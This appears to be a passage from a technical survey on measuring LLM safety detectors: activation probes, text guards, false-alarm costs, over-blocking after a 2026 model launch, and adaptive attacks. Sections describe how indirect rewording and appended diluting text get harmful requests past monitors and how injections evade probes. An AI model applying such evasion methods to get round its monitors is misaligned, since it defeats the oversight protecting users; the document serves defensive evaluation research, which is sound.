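MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random draw of the reference set, even with the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed. The mean AUROC stayed fairly stable. The random seeds in MTK's released settings gave the highest mean AUROC of 50 runs on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how MTK's designers chose those seeds. The published results are therefore close to the best the method produces, and a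 new implementation will probably do somewhat worse.

A few bad reference examples can also inflate a detector's AUROC. MTK's malicious reference prompts for Llama-2 accidentally included three scraps of broken formatting, which often ranked among the nearest neighbours of SAA attacks. Across 50 random reference sets, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these scraps (rank correlation 0.83), so part of MTK's good AUROC on this attack was due to dirty data. Cleaning the reference set would lower that AUROC but hardly change how many SAA attacks the detector caught at the 5% threshold.

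The experiments covered only four models, all from 2023 and 2024 and with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors, because they adapted HiddenDetect for all four models and GradSafe for all but Llama-2. ToxicChat and WildChat approximate real traffic but can't represent every product, and an automatic system assigned WildChat's labels.

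The attacks were published prompts, sent by people who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did know would probably evade it more often than the detection rates suggest. But a missed attack doesn't always cause harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had labelled harmful and found that only three contained help someone could act on.

The low detection rates seem unlikely to be specific to these detectors, though. The last-token probe in the typo study, by a different team, did about as badly at a 1% false positive rate on datasets left out of training.

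### Putting a price on each mistake

A target of 1% is a round number, and nothing about it says whether the false alarms are worth the attacks caught. An operator can instead assign a cost to each kind of mistake and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Kramár and colleagues did this for the Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They minimised

$$L(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

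where $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ at threshold $\tau$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts about cybersecurity. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore costs as much as ten points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false alarms on security questions.

Suppose a lower threshold would cut missed attacks from 14% to 10% but raise false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.5% to 1%. With one dataset of each kind, the weighted sum would rise from 95 (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 14) to 100 (50 × 1 + 5 × 10), so the operator should keep the current threshold. If missed attacks had a weight of 10 instead of 5, the sum would fall from 165 to 150 and the lower threshold would be better.

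These weights apply to rates, not to numbers of people. They treat a one-point rise in the false alarm rate as equal to a ten-point rise in the miss rate, which is different from valuing one annoyed user as highly as ten missed attacks. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 prompts and ten points of misses is ten attacks, so the weights imply accepting about 1,000 false alarms to stop one attack. With 10,000 attacks in a million prompts, they imply accepting only about ten. Kramár and colleagues justify the high weight on ordinary prompts by the rarity of attacks, but an operator who copied the weights without knowing how rare attacks are in their own traffic could end up with a very different policy.

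The weight of 2 affected only how Kramár and colleagues compared the finished detectors. It did not affect where they set the thresholds, because they chose those using data that contained ordinary prompts and attacks but no harmless security questions. The people who ask such questions are the most likely to set off a false alarm.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms fall mostly on people whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts from ordinary traffic, but 6.7% of short, harmless security prompts. The security prompts included questions about how a famous data breach happened, requests to check code for weaknesses, and questions from students on training platforms.

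If false alarms occurred independently, a programmer who sent 20 ordinary prompts in a day would have a 13% chance of at least one, and someone who sent 20 security questions would have a 75% chance. If security questions made up 2% of a product's traffic and the probe flagged 0.7% of everything else, security questions would account for about 16% of the false alarms.

The same pattern appears without reading hidden states. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the same prompts, it flagged 0.3% of the ordinary ones and 14.1% of the short security ones, an even larger gap than the probe's. Security work involves the same vocabulary and often the same steps as an attack. The difference may lie in who is asking and whether they have permission, which a prompt rarely proves.

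Harmless questions that contain violent verbs, such as how to kill a frozen program or shoot a portrait in bad light, also cause false alarms. Doda's tests showed that last-token probes often flag them. Questions from a nurse about a fatal dose, or from a biology student about how a virus enters a cell, are harder to judge because the subject is dangerous and only the purpose is harmless.

An overall FPR hides differences between groups of prompts. A detector that flags 10% of medical questions and 0.8% of everything else would still meet a 1% target if medical questions were 2% of the traffic. An operator can find these differences by measuring the FPR separately for security, medicine, biology and harmless questions with alarming words, using enough prompts in each group to make the rate meaningful. A group with a high FPR may need more matched negatives in the training data, or a milder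 response to a flag, such as a second check before anything reaches the user.

### Legitimate users blocked in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately accepted many false alarms. It judged the underlying model dangerous enough in cybersecurity and biology to need unusually broad safeguards. When these safeguards flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model answers instead.

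An internal detector was partly responsible for the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic by reading the model's activations. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which decides whether to block them using both its own assessment and the probe's output. A false alarm was therefore an error of the combined system, and outsiders can't tell how much each part contributed.

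Anthropic also intended some of these blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers flag a range of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. The margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to detect a newly reported technique for bypassing the safeguards. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

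What counts as a false alarm depends on the operator's rules. In a later list of permitted and blocked uses, Anthropic treats debugging, log analysis and security training as harmless, so blocking any of them is a false alarm. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, is in a category that Anthropic intends to block because it can't check who has permission. The false positive rate therefore doesn't include professional testers who are blocked, even though they have done nothing wrong.

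Over-blocking went further in biology, but there is no evidence that an internal detector caused it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false alarms. It describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems trained on data built from written rules, and doesn't mention activations. A probe might still be involved, but the breadth of the rules is enough to explain the over-blocking.

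*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test of how often false alarms occur, gave the model 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

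One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older Claude model answered all 120 questions, so the new safeguards almost certainly caused the blocks. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance, and the rates apply only to the settings on the day of the test. The cybersecurity safeguards, which include a probe, blocked none of the computer security questions. But textbook questions are an easy case, and the cybersecurity false alarms the company describes involve practical work on code.

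Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a routing company said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. These reports are anecdotal, but they suggest that people who expect interruptions may take their harmless work elsewhere, a loss that an error rate doesn't measure.

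In August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of that second drop came from a policy change that lets the new version search for software vulnerabilities, which the old one often couldn't do. Neither percentage measures the share of harmless requests that the safeguards still block. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless uses and are more likely to trigger than those of its Opus 5 model. A threshold can't take into account who is making a request, but professionals in both fields can apply for verified access with looser safeguards.

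The online commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the company's choice, arguing that the public wouldn't have had the stronger model at all without broad safeguards. Being sent back to the weaker model about 5% of the time is therefore better than using the weaker one all the time. This is a good argument where a fallback exists, but it is weaker for developers who use the API, where a flagged request fails unless they set up a fallback themselves. In the exam test, which ran through the company's coding tool, each block arrived as an error message, and one such error can halt a longer job that is otherwise working.

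## Whether the detector catches what the model would not refuse

A safety-trained model already refuses many harmful requests, so a detector that flags only those requests prevents almost nothing. A detector adds protection only when it flags harmful requests that the model would have answered.

### Recall on answered requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and would refuse 900 of them. Two invented detectors get these results:

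| | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Overall recall | Harmful answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 880 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 90% | 80 |
| Detector B | 500 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 58% | 20 |

Most published tests would rank A far above B, although B stops four times as many harmful answers. Recall on answered requests leaves out the requests that the model refuses anyway:

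$$R_{\text{answered}} = \frac{\text{answered harmful requests that the detector flags}}{\text{all harmful requests that the model answers}}$$

By this measure, A scores 20% and B scores 80%.

Catching a request that the model refused once can still be useful, because models usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same request on a later try. If a model answers a request 10% of the time, someone who sends it eight times has a 57% chance of getting at least one answer. A detector that flags the request will normally flag it every time. A test should therefore try each request several times before counting it as refused.

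### The same requests in softer words

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured seven monitors' recall on harmful requests that the protected model, Gemma-4-31B, answered. The full set of 647 harmful requests came from three public collections. Each request had a blunt version that stated its aim outright, a direct version that stated it plainly, and an indirect version that only implied it. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. In a sample of 100 requests, one human annotator judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of cases, and another judged that they did in 100%.

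Karne drew eight responses to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Gemma's answers suggest that a request can stay harmful when it is worded indirectly, so the model is not necessarily right to answer it. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

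Four of the monitors were guard models, which read only the text. The other three read Gemma's hidden states: a linear probe on the request's last token, an attention probe over the whole input, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's hidden state with the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table shows the results on the indirect versions, except for the last column, which covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly.

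| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
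| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The internal monitors caught slightly more of the refused requests than the best text guards did, but less than half as many of the answered ones as gpt-oss-safeguard. The attention probe's AUROC of 0.92 gives no hint of this. (The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are majority votes over three runs, because 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run.)

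Looser thresholds reduced the number of missed requests but didn't eliminate them. At a 10% false positive rate, which few products could tolerate, the attention probe still missed 93 of the 344 requests and the linear probe missed 107. With thresholds set for a 1% rate on LMSYS-Chat, a different collection of real conversations, they missed nearly all of the requests, 328 and 326 respectively.

In the table, Gemma answered and refused different requests, so severity could explain part of the gap. Perhaps Gemma answers the milder requests and the monitors flag the worse ones. Karne checked this for the text guards by splitting the requests into eight kinds of harm. Taken together, the guards caught a larger share of refused than answered requests in every category. Severity can still vary within a category, but it can't explain why the same request gets through after rewording.

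However, the indirect versions differed from the blunt ones in length as well as explicitness, with a median of 46 tokens against 32. Only 14 of the original requests were indirect, so a language model wrote almost all the indirect versions, and its style may differ from that of real users.

### A shared dependence on blunt wording

To explain the gap, Karne measured how far each request's hidden state lies along Gemma's harmfulness direction, in units of the standard deviation among harmless prompts. Among the indirect versions, this distance averaged 3.1 for requests Gemma refused and 1.2 for those it answered. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, between the two averages. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the distance was on average 3.8 lower for the answered version than for the blunt one.

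The equivalent reading for refusal fell by 5.7 on the same requests. Softer wording therefore weakens both the model's tendency to refuse and the signal the detector needs. This is a serious problem for internal detectors in particular, because they depend on how the model they are supposed to back up represents a request.

Text guards have a similar weakness, even though they don't read Gemma's hidden states. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's hidden states from the indirect to the blunt versions of requests, then added it to the hidden states of other indirect requests without changing their text. Adding half of this change raised the share flagged from 26% to 91%, and adding all of it raised the share to 100%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

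A change computed only from indirect and blunt versions of *harmless* requests raised the share to 96%. The guard evidently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne tried this on only one guard and says the result is consistent with a shared cause but does not prove one.

### Why combining monitors helped little

The best pair of monitors (WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard) caught only slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when both setups flagged the same share of harmless prompts. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116.

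When two monitors had to share a 1% false-alarm budget, flagging an input if either monitor flagged it never beat using the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for only one of the 21 pairs, cutting the number of inputs let through from 153 to 133. Flagging an input if any of the seven monitors flagged it let through 184.

Most of this loss seems to come from the stricter threshold that each monitor needs when two share a budget, and less from the monitors missing the same requests, which is Karne's explanation. The best pair let through 163 requests. If its two monitors had made unrelated mistakes, it would still have let through 149, only slightly fewer than the best single monitor.

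The mistakes of gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe were almost unrelated. The pair let through 201 requests, close to the 203 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This fits the earlier finding in *Activation Monitoring* that probes and text classifiers fail on different inputs, but the pair still did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. A cascade distributes its false alarms differently, but a later check can't catch a request that the first one let through.

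### Retraining a text guard

Karne also tried to train Qwen3Guard not to depend on wording, using 450 of the harmful requests. The table shows results on requests and prompts left out of training, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
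| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with harmless requests that contain alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The third row is another case of shortcut learning. Indirect wording appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this, for the same reason that matched negatives helped the injection probes. Retraining also raised average recall on 24 outside collections of harmful requests, from 44% to 55% with the fourth row's data and to 52% with the fifth row's.

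The usual remedy for false alarms, training on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, did much worse. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the second row's training data, recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. These prompts are mostly indirect questions about risky subjects, so the guard probably learned that such questions are safe. When Karne added the same prompts to the fourth row's data, which includes indirect harmful requests, the guard still caught 91% of answered requests. But its average recall on the outside collections fell from 55% to 44%, cancelling the entire gain from retraining. Including harmful examples in a similar style therefore prevented the damage only on requests like those in the training data.

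Retraining Llama Guard 3 gave a similar improvement, raising the share of answered requests it flagged from 5% to 90%, but even with the best recipe it then flagged 13% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Karne didn't retrain the probes or Latent Guard, so it is unclear whether an internal detector would improve as much. It might not, because a probe can only use any trace of the aim left in the protected model's hidden states.

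### Harm signals that survive a jailbreak

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks can succeed while much of the internal signal remains. They tried about 10,000 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the attack. This left 378 prompt pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

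They measured how strongly the output of each attention head points in the direction associated with refusal. Attention heads are the parallel parts of each attention step, and each can draw on different tokens. Under attack, about 20 heads in each model, concentrated in the early layers, pointed less towards refusal, while another 17 to 19, mostly in the middle layers, pointed more strongly towards it.

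The early heads seem to matter most for refusal. Directly weakening eight of them made Llama-3 comply with 95% of the harmful requests it otherwise refused, while weakening 21 random heads made it comply with only 4%. A model can therefore stop refusing while other heads still respond strongly to the prompt.

The signal did weaken, though. The average activation strength of heads in the middle layers was 44% lower for successful attacks than for plain harmful requests on Llama-2 (0.222 against 0.397), and 28% lower on Llama-3. Yin and colleagues don't report this average for harmless prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining activation indicates harm.

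The two studies mostly concern different manipulations. Many of Yin and colleagues' attacks add text around a harmful request but leave its own words in the prompt, where a detector can still find them. Karne's rewrites replace those words, so no explicit request remains. It makes sense that the harm signal would survive added text better than rewriting.

Yin and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens supports this reading. The words of the request affected the two groups of heads about equally. The text added by the attack lowered the early group by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the middle group by about the same amount. Part of the surviving signal may therefore be a response to the jailbreak template, which a softly worded request lacks.

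However, some of the attacks came from PAIR, a method in which another language model rewrites the request, and those rewrites could resemble Karne's softening. Yin and colleagues don't break down the results by attack method. The two studies also used different models, so a direct test would have to apply both manipulations to the same requests on one model.

Yin and colleagues also do not report how many of the answered attacks a detector would catch. Their detector averages the strongest signals from many heads, and they tested it on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3, its average F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for treating the model's refusals as flags. On Llama-2, it did slightly worse than the refusals on two of the three adversarial datasets.

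These scores combine results for requests that the model would answer and requests that it would refuse, and the thresholds were not set for a low false positive rate. The Llama-3 detector flagged 58% of a difficult set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The signal persists, which is encouraging for detecting wrapped requests, but these results don't show that a detector could use it at a 1% false positive rate.

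### Injections that the model would ignore

With prompt injections, a detector can also do harm by catching attacks that would have failed. If a model would ignore the line about the pancake recipe, rejecting the whole email deprives the user of a summary without any benefit. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore try to reject only the injections that the model would follow.

Their detector uses attention weights, which measure how much a head draws on each token. For every head, it adds up the weights that the prompt's last token gives to the operator's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and to the outside text, $S_{\text{data}}$. It then computes

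$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head gives 30% of its weight to the instructions, 10% to the outside text and 60% to formatting tokens, $\rho$ is 0.75. A successful injection tends to lower $\rho$ in certain heads, because they draw more on the outside text.

Two linear probes take these ratios as input. One predicts whether the text contains an injection, and the other, trained only on injections, predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores are above their thresholds. The ratios are available before the model starts writing, and the check doesn't require a second model.

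The tests covered six models and four tasks: classifying sentiment, translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. The table shows the results for sentiment classification on Qwen3-8B, with 500 injections per row. Each set of instructions adds one safeguard to the set above it.

| Operator's instructions | Injections the model resisted | Resisted injections rejected by BASIS | All injections that still succeeded |
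|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task description | 322 | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Task moved to the system prompt | 235 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Tags around the outside text | 457 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Cue for where the answer starts | 450 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Task repeated after the outside text | 500 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Order to ignore embedded instructions | 500 | 0% | 0% |

A version that used only the first probe rejected every injection the model resisted. With the last two sets of instructions, no injection worked even without a detector, so a detector could only have made the product worse. An operator should probably try better instructions before building a detector.

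Averaged over all models and tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful injections, rejected 18.4% of those the model resisted, and passed all the clean inputs. A single probe trained to predict success did almost as well, catching 92.9% and rejecting 18.7%. Training on the outcome of each attack therefore matters much more than having two probes. The score for whether an injection is present predicted poorly whether it would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.95 for the second probe.

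Detection was much harder for translation on Qwen3-32B. With tags around the outside text, the model followed 359 of 500 injections. BASIS missed 94 of these, or 26%, and rejected 31 of the 141 that the model did not follow. A translator has to process every sentence of the outside text, including any instructions in it, so attention may be a less reliable sign that the model is obeying them.

These tests are also easier than real use. Every injection was an instruction to output one exact phrase, so success was simple to define. A real injection might change one fact in a summary or cause an agent to make a payment. Qin and colleagues trained separate probes for each model and task, on the same kinds of attack used in the main tests. The first probe separated injections from clean text with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, which suggests that the attacks were very easy to recognise.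 When an attacker could see the detector's scores, the share of successful injections caught fell to 73% in the worst of four tests.

### Measuring the added protection

To measure what a detector adds, an operator has to run the model without it first and record which attacks work. If $a$ is the share of attacks that succeed without a detector, the share that still succeed with one is

$$a_{\text{left}} = a\,(1 - R_{\text{answered}})$$

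Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests. The attention probe would have reduced this to 41% and gpt-oss-safeguard to 24%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Gemma answered only 1.9% of the blunt requests, so even a perfect detector could have prevented very few answers.

Likewise, a false alarm on a harmless prompt deprives the user of an answer only if the model would have given one. For prompt injections, the test should also measure how often the detector stops a task that the model would have completed correctly despite the attack.

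These measurements apply to one model with one set of instructions. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of Karne's indirect requests and Gemma answered 340, so an operator must measure again which requests get answered whenever the model changes. The test should count harmful answers separately from harmless ones, and compare the detector with other uses of the same false-alarm budget, such as a text guard. A probe may still be the better choice if the guard is too expensive to run on all traffic.

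A good test also needs enough attacks that work, which can be hard to collect for a model that refuses well. The attention probe caught 9 of the 12 blunt requests that Gemma answered, a recall of 75%. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

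## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Almost all the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and changes the input to get past it. How hard this is depends largely on what the attacker can see.

### What the attacker can see

| Access | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Published attacks and no knowledge of the detector | Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum |
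| Queries only | The ability to send inputs and see which are flagged, and sometimes their scores | A customer of a hosted chatbot |
| Full | The weights of the model and the detector | Someone running an open model with a published probe |

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) also considers an attacker who knows a detector's design and training method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Many internal detectors are exposed to this kind of attacker, because if a model's weights are public, anyone can compute its hidden states and train a similar probe to practise on. In one of the paper's image tests, 90% of the attacks built against a similar detector also fooled the original, and allowing slightly larger changes to the images raised this to 98%.

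An attacker who can only send queries learns less from each attempt. A refusal shows only that the input was flagged, while an exact score also shows how close it came to passing. An operator can hide the scores, limit attempts and close suspicious accounts.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

Recall on a fixed set of attacks is an average, but an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a detector has a 99% chance of catching each variant of an attack, independently of the others. Someone who tries 200 variants then has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, even without learning anything from the failures.

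Published attacks are also unusually easy to detect, because their makers needed to fool the model and had no reason to evade a probe. For example, the selected Gemini probe missed few jailbreaks based on publicly known methods, but it missed many of the requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images from seven papers, including both scores that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. They evaded all ten when they had full access. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple datasets.

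Three of the ten detectors relied on a neural network trained to recognise attacks. On handwritten digits, two of them caught about 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know they were there. When the attacker had full access, every attack got past both, with changes to the images only about 10% larger.

Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty score was the hardest to beat. It caught 75% of attacks on digits and 95% of attacks on small colour photographs when the attacker didn't know about the detector. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it. They worked out why the attack was failing, changed it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. A team that stopped after the first attempt could have reported the 60% detection rate as evidence of robustness.

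### Detection and classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector of altered images would also solve much of the problem of classifying them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because that problem was so difficult and rejecting the images seemed easier, so the proof gives a reason to have expected these failures.

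Here a detector means a classifier that can also reject an input. Take a photograph $x$ of a panda. The detector is robust for $x$ at distance $e$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ itself and labels it "panda".
- It either rejects or labels "panda" every altered version within distance $e$ of $x$.

A robust classifier can't reject anything, so it has to label every altered version "panda". Tramèr uses the detector to build such a classifier for any altered image $\hat{x}$ at most $e/2$ away from $x$, as follows.

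1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always finds something, because the original photograph is within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$ first, but that image can't be far from the original:

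$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e$$

Within distance $e$ of $x$, the detector labels every image that it accepts "panda", so $x'$ gives the right answer.

A number line shows why the distance halves. Suppose the original image is at 0 and $e = 4$. If the attacker moves the image to 2, the search covers 0 to 4, which includes the original and stays inside the detector's guarantee. If the attacker moves it to 3, the search covers 1 to 5, which misses the original and could return an accepted image beyond 4 with a wrong label.

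Nobody could run this classifier, because it has to search an astronomical number of images and there is no known quick way to do so. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust just by spending more computing time on each image. The evidence suggests that they lack training data instead. A robustness claim about a detector should therefore be as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at half the distance.

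Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than the best one known. For example, the results for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, while the best classifier reached 59% on images altered by the same amount.

The implied accuracy is 100% minus every kind of error. One detector from 2021 had 5% ordinary classification errors, up to 20% false alarms and up to 19% missed attacks, which leaves at least 56%, but the best classifier scored 10% at half the distance. Its designers had tested the detector against an informed attacker, but given this gap, their attack was probably too weak.

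The argument doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, since its designers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. Most of the papers had also tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr interpreted their results as claims about the worst case. But where researchers can prove robustness instead of estimating it, the results fit the theory well. For example, one classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at a given distance, and a detector has 37% at twice that distance.

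### Why the proof does not carry over to prompts

The proof applies only to attackers who make small changes, measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that this excludes stickers placed on an image, because researchers usually measure a sticker's size in a way that breaks the inequality.

Someone writing a jailbreak has no such limit. One could define a distance between texts, such as the number of words that differ, but it would be a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Changing "bomb" to "bread" turns a harmful question into a harmless one. Karne's softened requests kept their aim even though most of the wording changed.

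Jailbreaks also violate the condition that the detector accepts the original input, because the original is a harmful request that the system should reject even when it is stated plainly. The search in step 2 might then have no accepted input to find, and there would be no correct label to recover.

Prompt injections fit the argument better. Without the pancake line, the email is harmless, and the right response is the summary the user would have got from that version. A detector that caught every small insertion might therefore provide a slow way to recover that summary. But changing a few words in an email can change its correct summary, so the proof would need more assumptions even for prompt injections.

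The reason for suspicion still applies. If a simple probe appears to stop every attack on a model that nobody knows how to make robust, it is more likely that the test was weak than that the probe is a breakthrough.

### Before and after, in defenders' own tests

Some designers of internal detectors now run attacks that use knowledge of the detector themselves. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a probe that detects injections in Qwen3-4B while the model plays a customer service agent. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tests a detector of harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention.

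In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) tested a small network that reads the token vectors of Mamba-130M before any layer has processed them, so it barely counts as an internal detector.

| Detector | Attacker's access | False-positive rate | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection probe (Wen and colleagues) | Full | 5% | 100% | 48% |
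| Averaging detector, default threshold (Bosco and Srinivasan) | Full | Under 1% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, threshold set on harmless prompts | Full | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Token-vector detector, plain requests (Thapliyal) | Queries only | 56% on difficult harmless prompts | 100% | 7% |
| The same | Full | 56% on difficult harmless prompts | 100% | 0% |

An attacker who knew about the injection probe could get more than half of the injections past it while the model still obeyed them. Earlier tests had not revealed this weakness. In those tests, the probe caught every attack in five kinds of disguise, including misspellings that replaced letters with digits, synonyms and encoded text.

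The same attacks barely affected a separate classifier that reads only the text, whose recall fell from 62.5% to 60.0%. If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, running both would have caught 79% of the attacks, at a combined false-positive rate of up to 10%. But the attacker had targeted only the probe, and one who knew about both detectors would target both. Wen and colleagues call the probe a complementary signal, not a standalone defence.

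All four recall figures are multiples of 1/40, so the test may have used only 40 attacks. In that case, the probe's true recall could be from about 33% to 63%. BASIS, the attention-based injection detector, held up better against an attacker who could see its scores, even in its worst test.

Other researchers have shown that attackers can evade activation monitors in language models. An attacker can also reverse confidence scores without changing the model's answer.

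### A collapse caused by the threshold

In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, the largest drop in the table, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. The detector averages over a prompt's tokens and flags any prompt that scores above 0, the score at which it estimates a 50% chance of harm. Harmful prompts had a median score of 7.8. The attacker added text that lowered the median to −7.7, and the detector accepted all of the harmful prompts.

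But harmless prompts scored around −24, far below the attacked ones. A threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts would have been about −18 and would still have caught every attack. The default threshold was far above the harmless scores, so an attacker only had to get the score below that threshold, even if it stayed well above those of harmless prompts.

Averaging is still a weak choice because, as Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge, specially written text could in principle push the average below the stricter threshold too. They propose replacing it with the softmax rule from the earlier comparison of pooling methods, adding a setting for how strongly high-scoring tokens dominate.

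The attack on the averaging detector hardly changed the softmax score, which went from 46.0 to 45.7. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new rule caught every attack, including those aimed at it. Taking the maximum token score also caught every attack aimed at the averaging detector.

The added text came after the harmful request, and a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker therefore couldn't change the scores of the request's own tokens and could only try to dilute them. The weighting prevents most dilution if the harmful tokens score far above the rest. They did here, which is why the detector still worked with 256 harmless sentences added.

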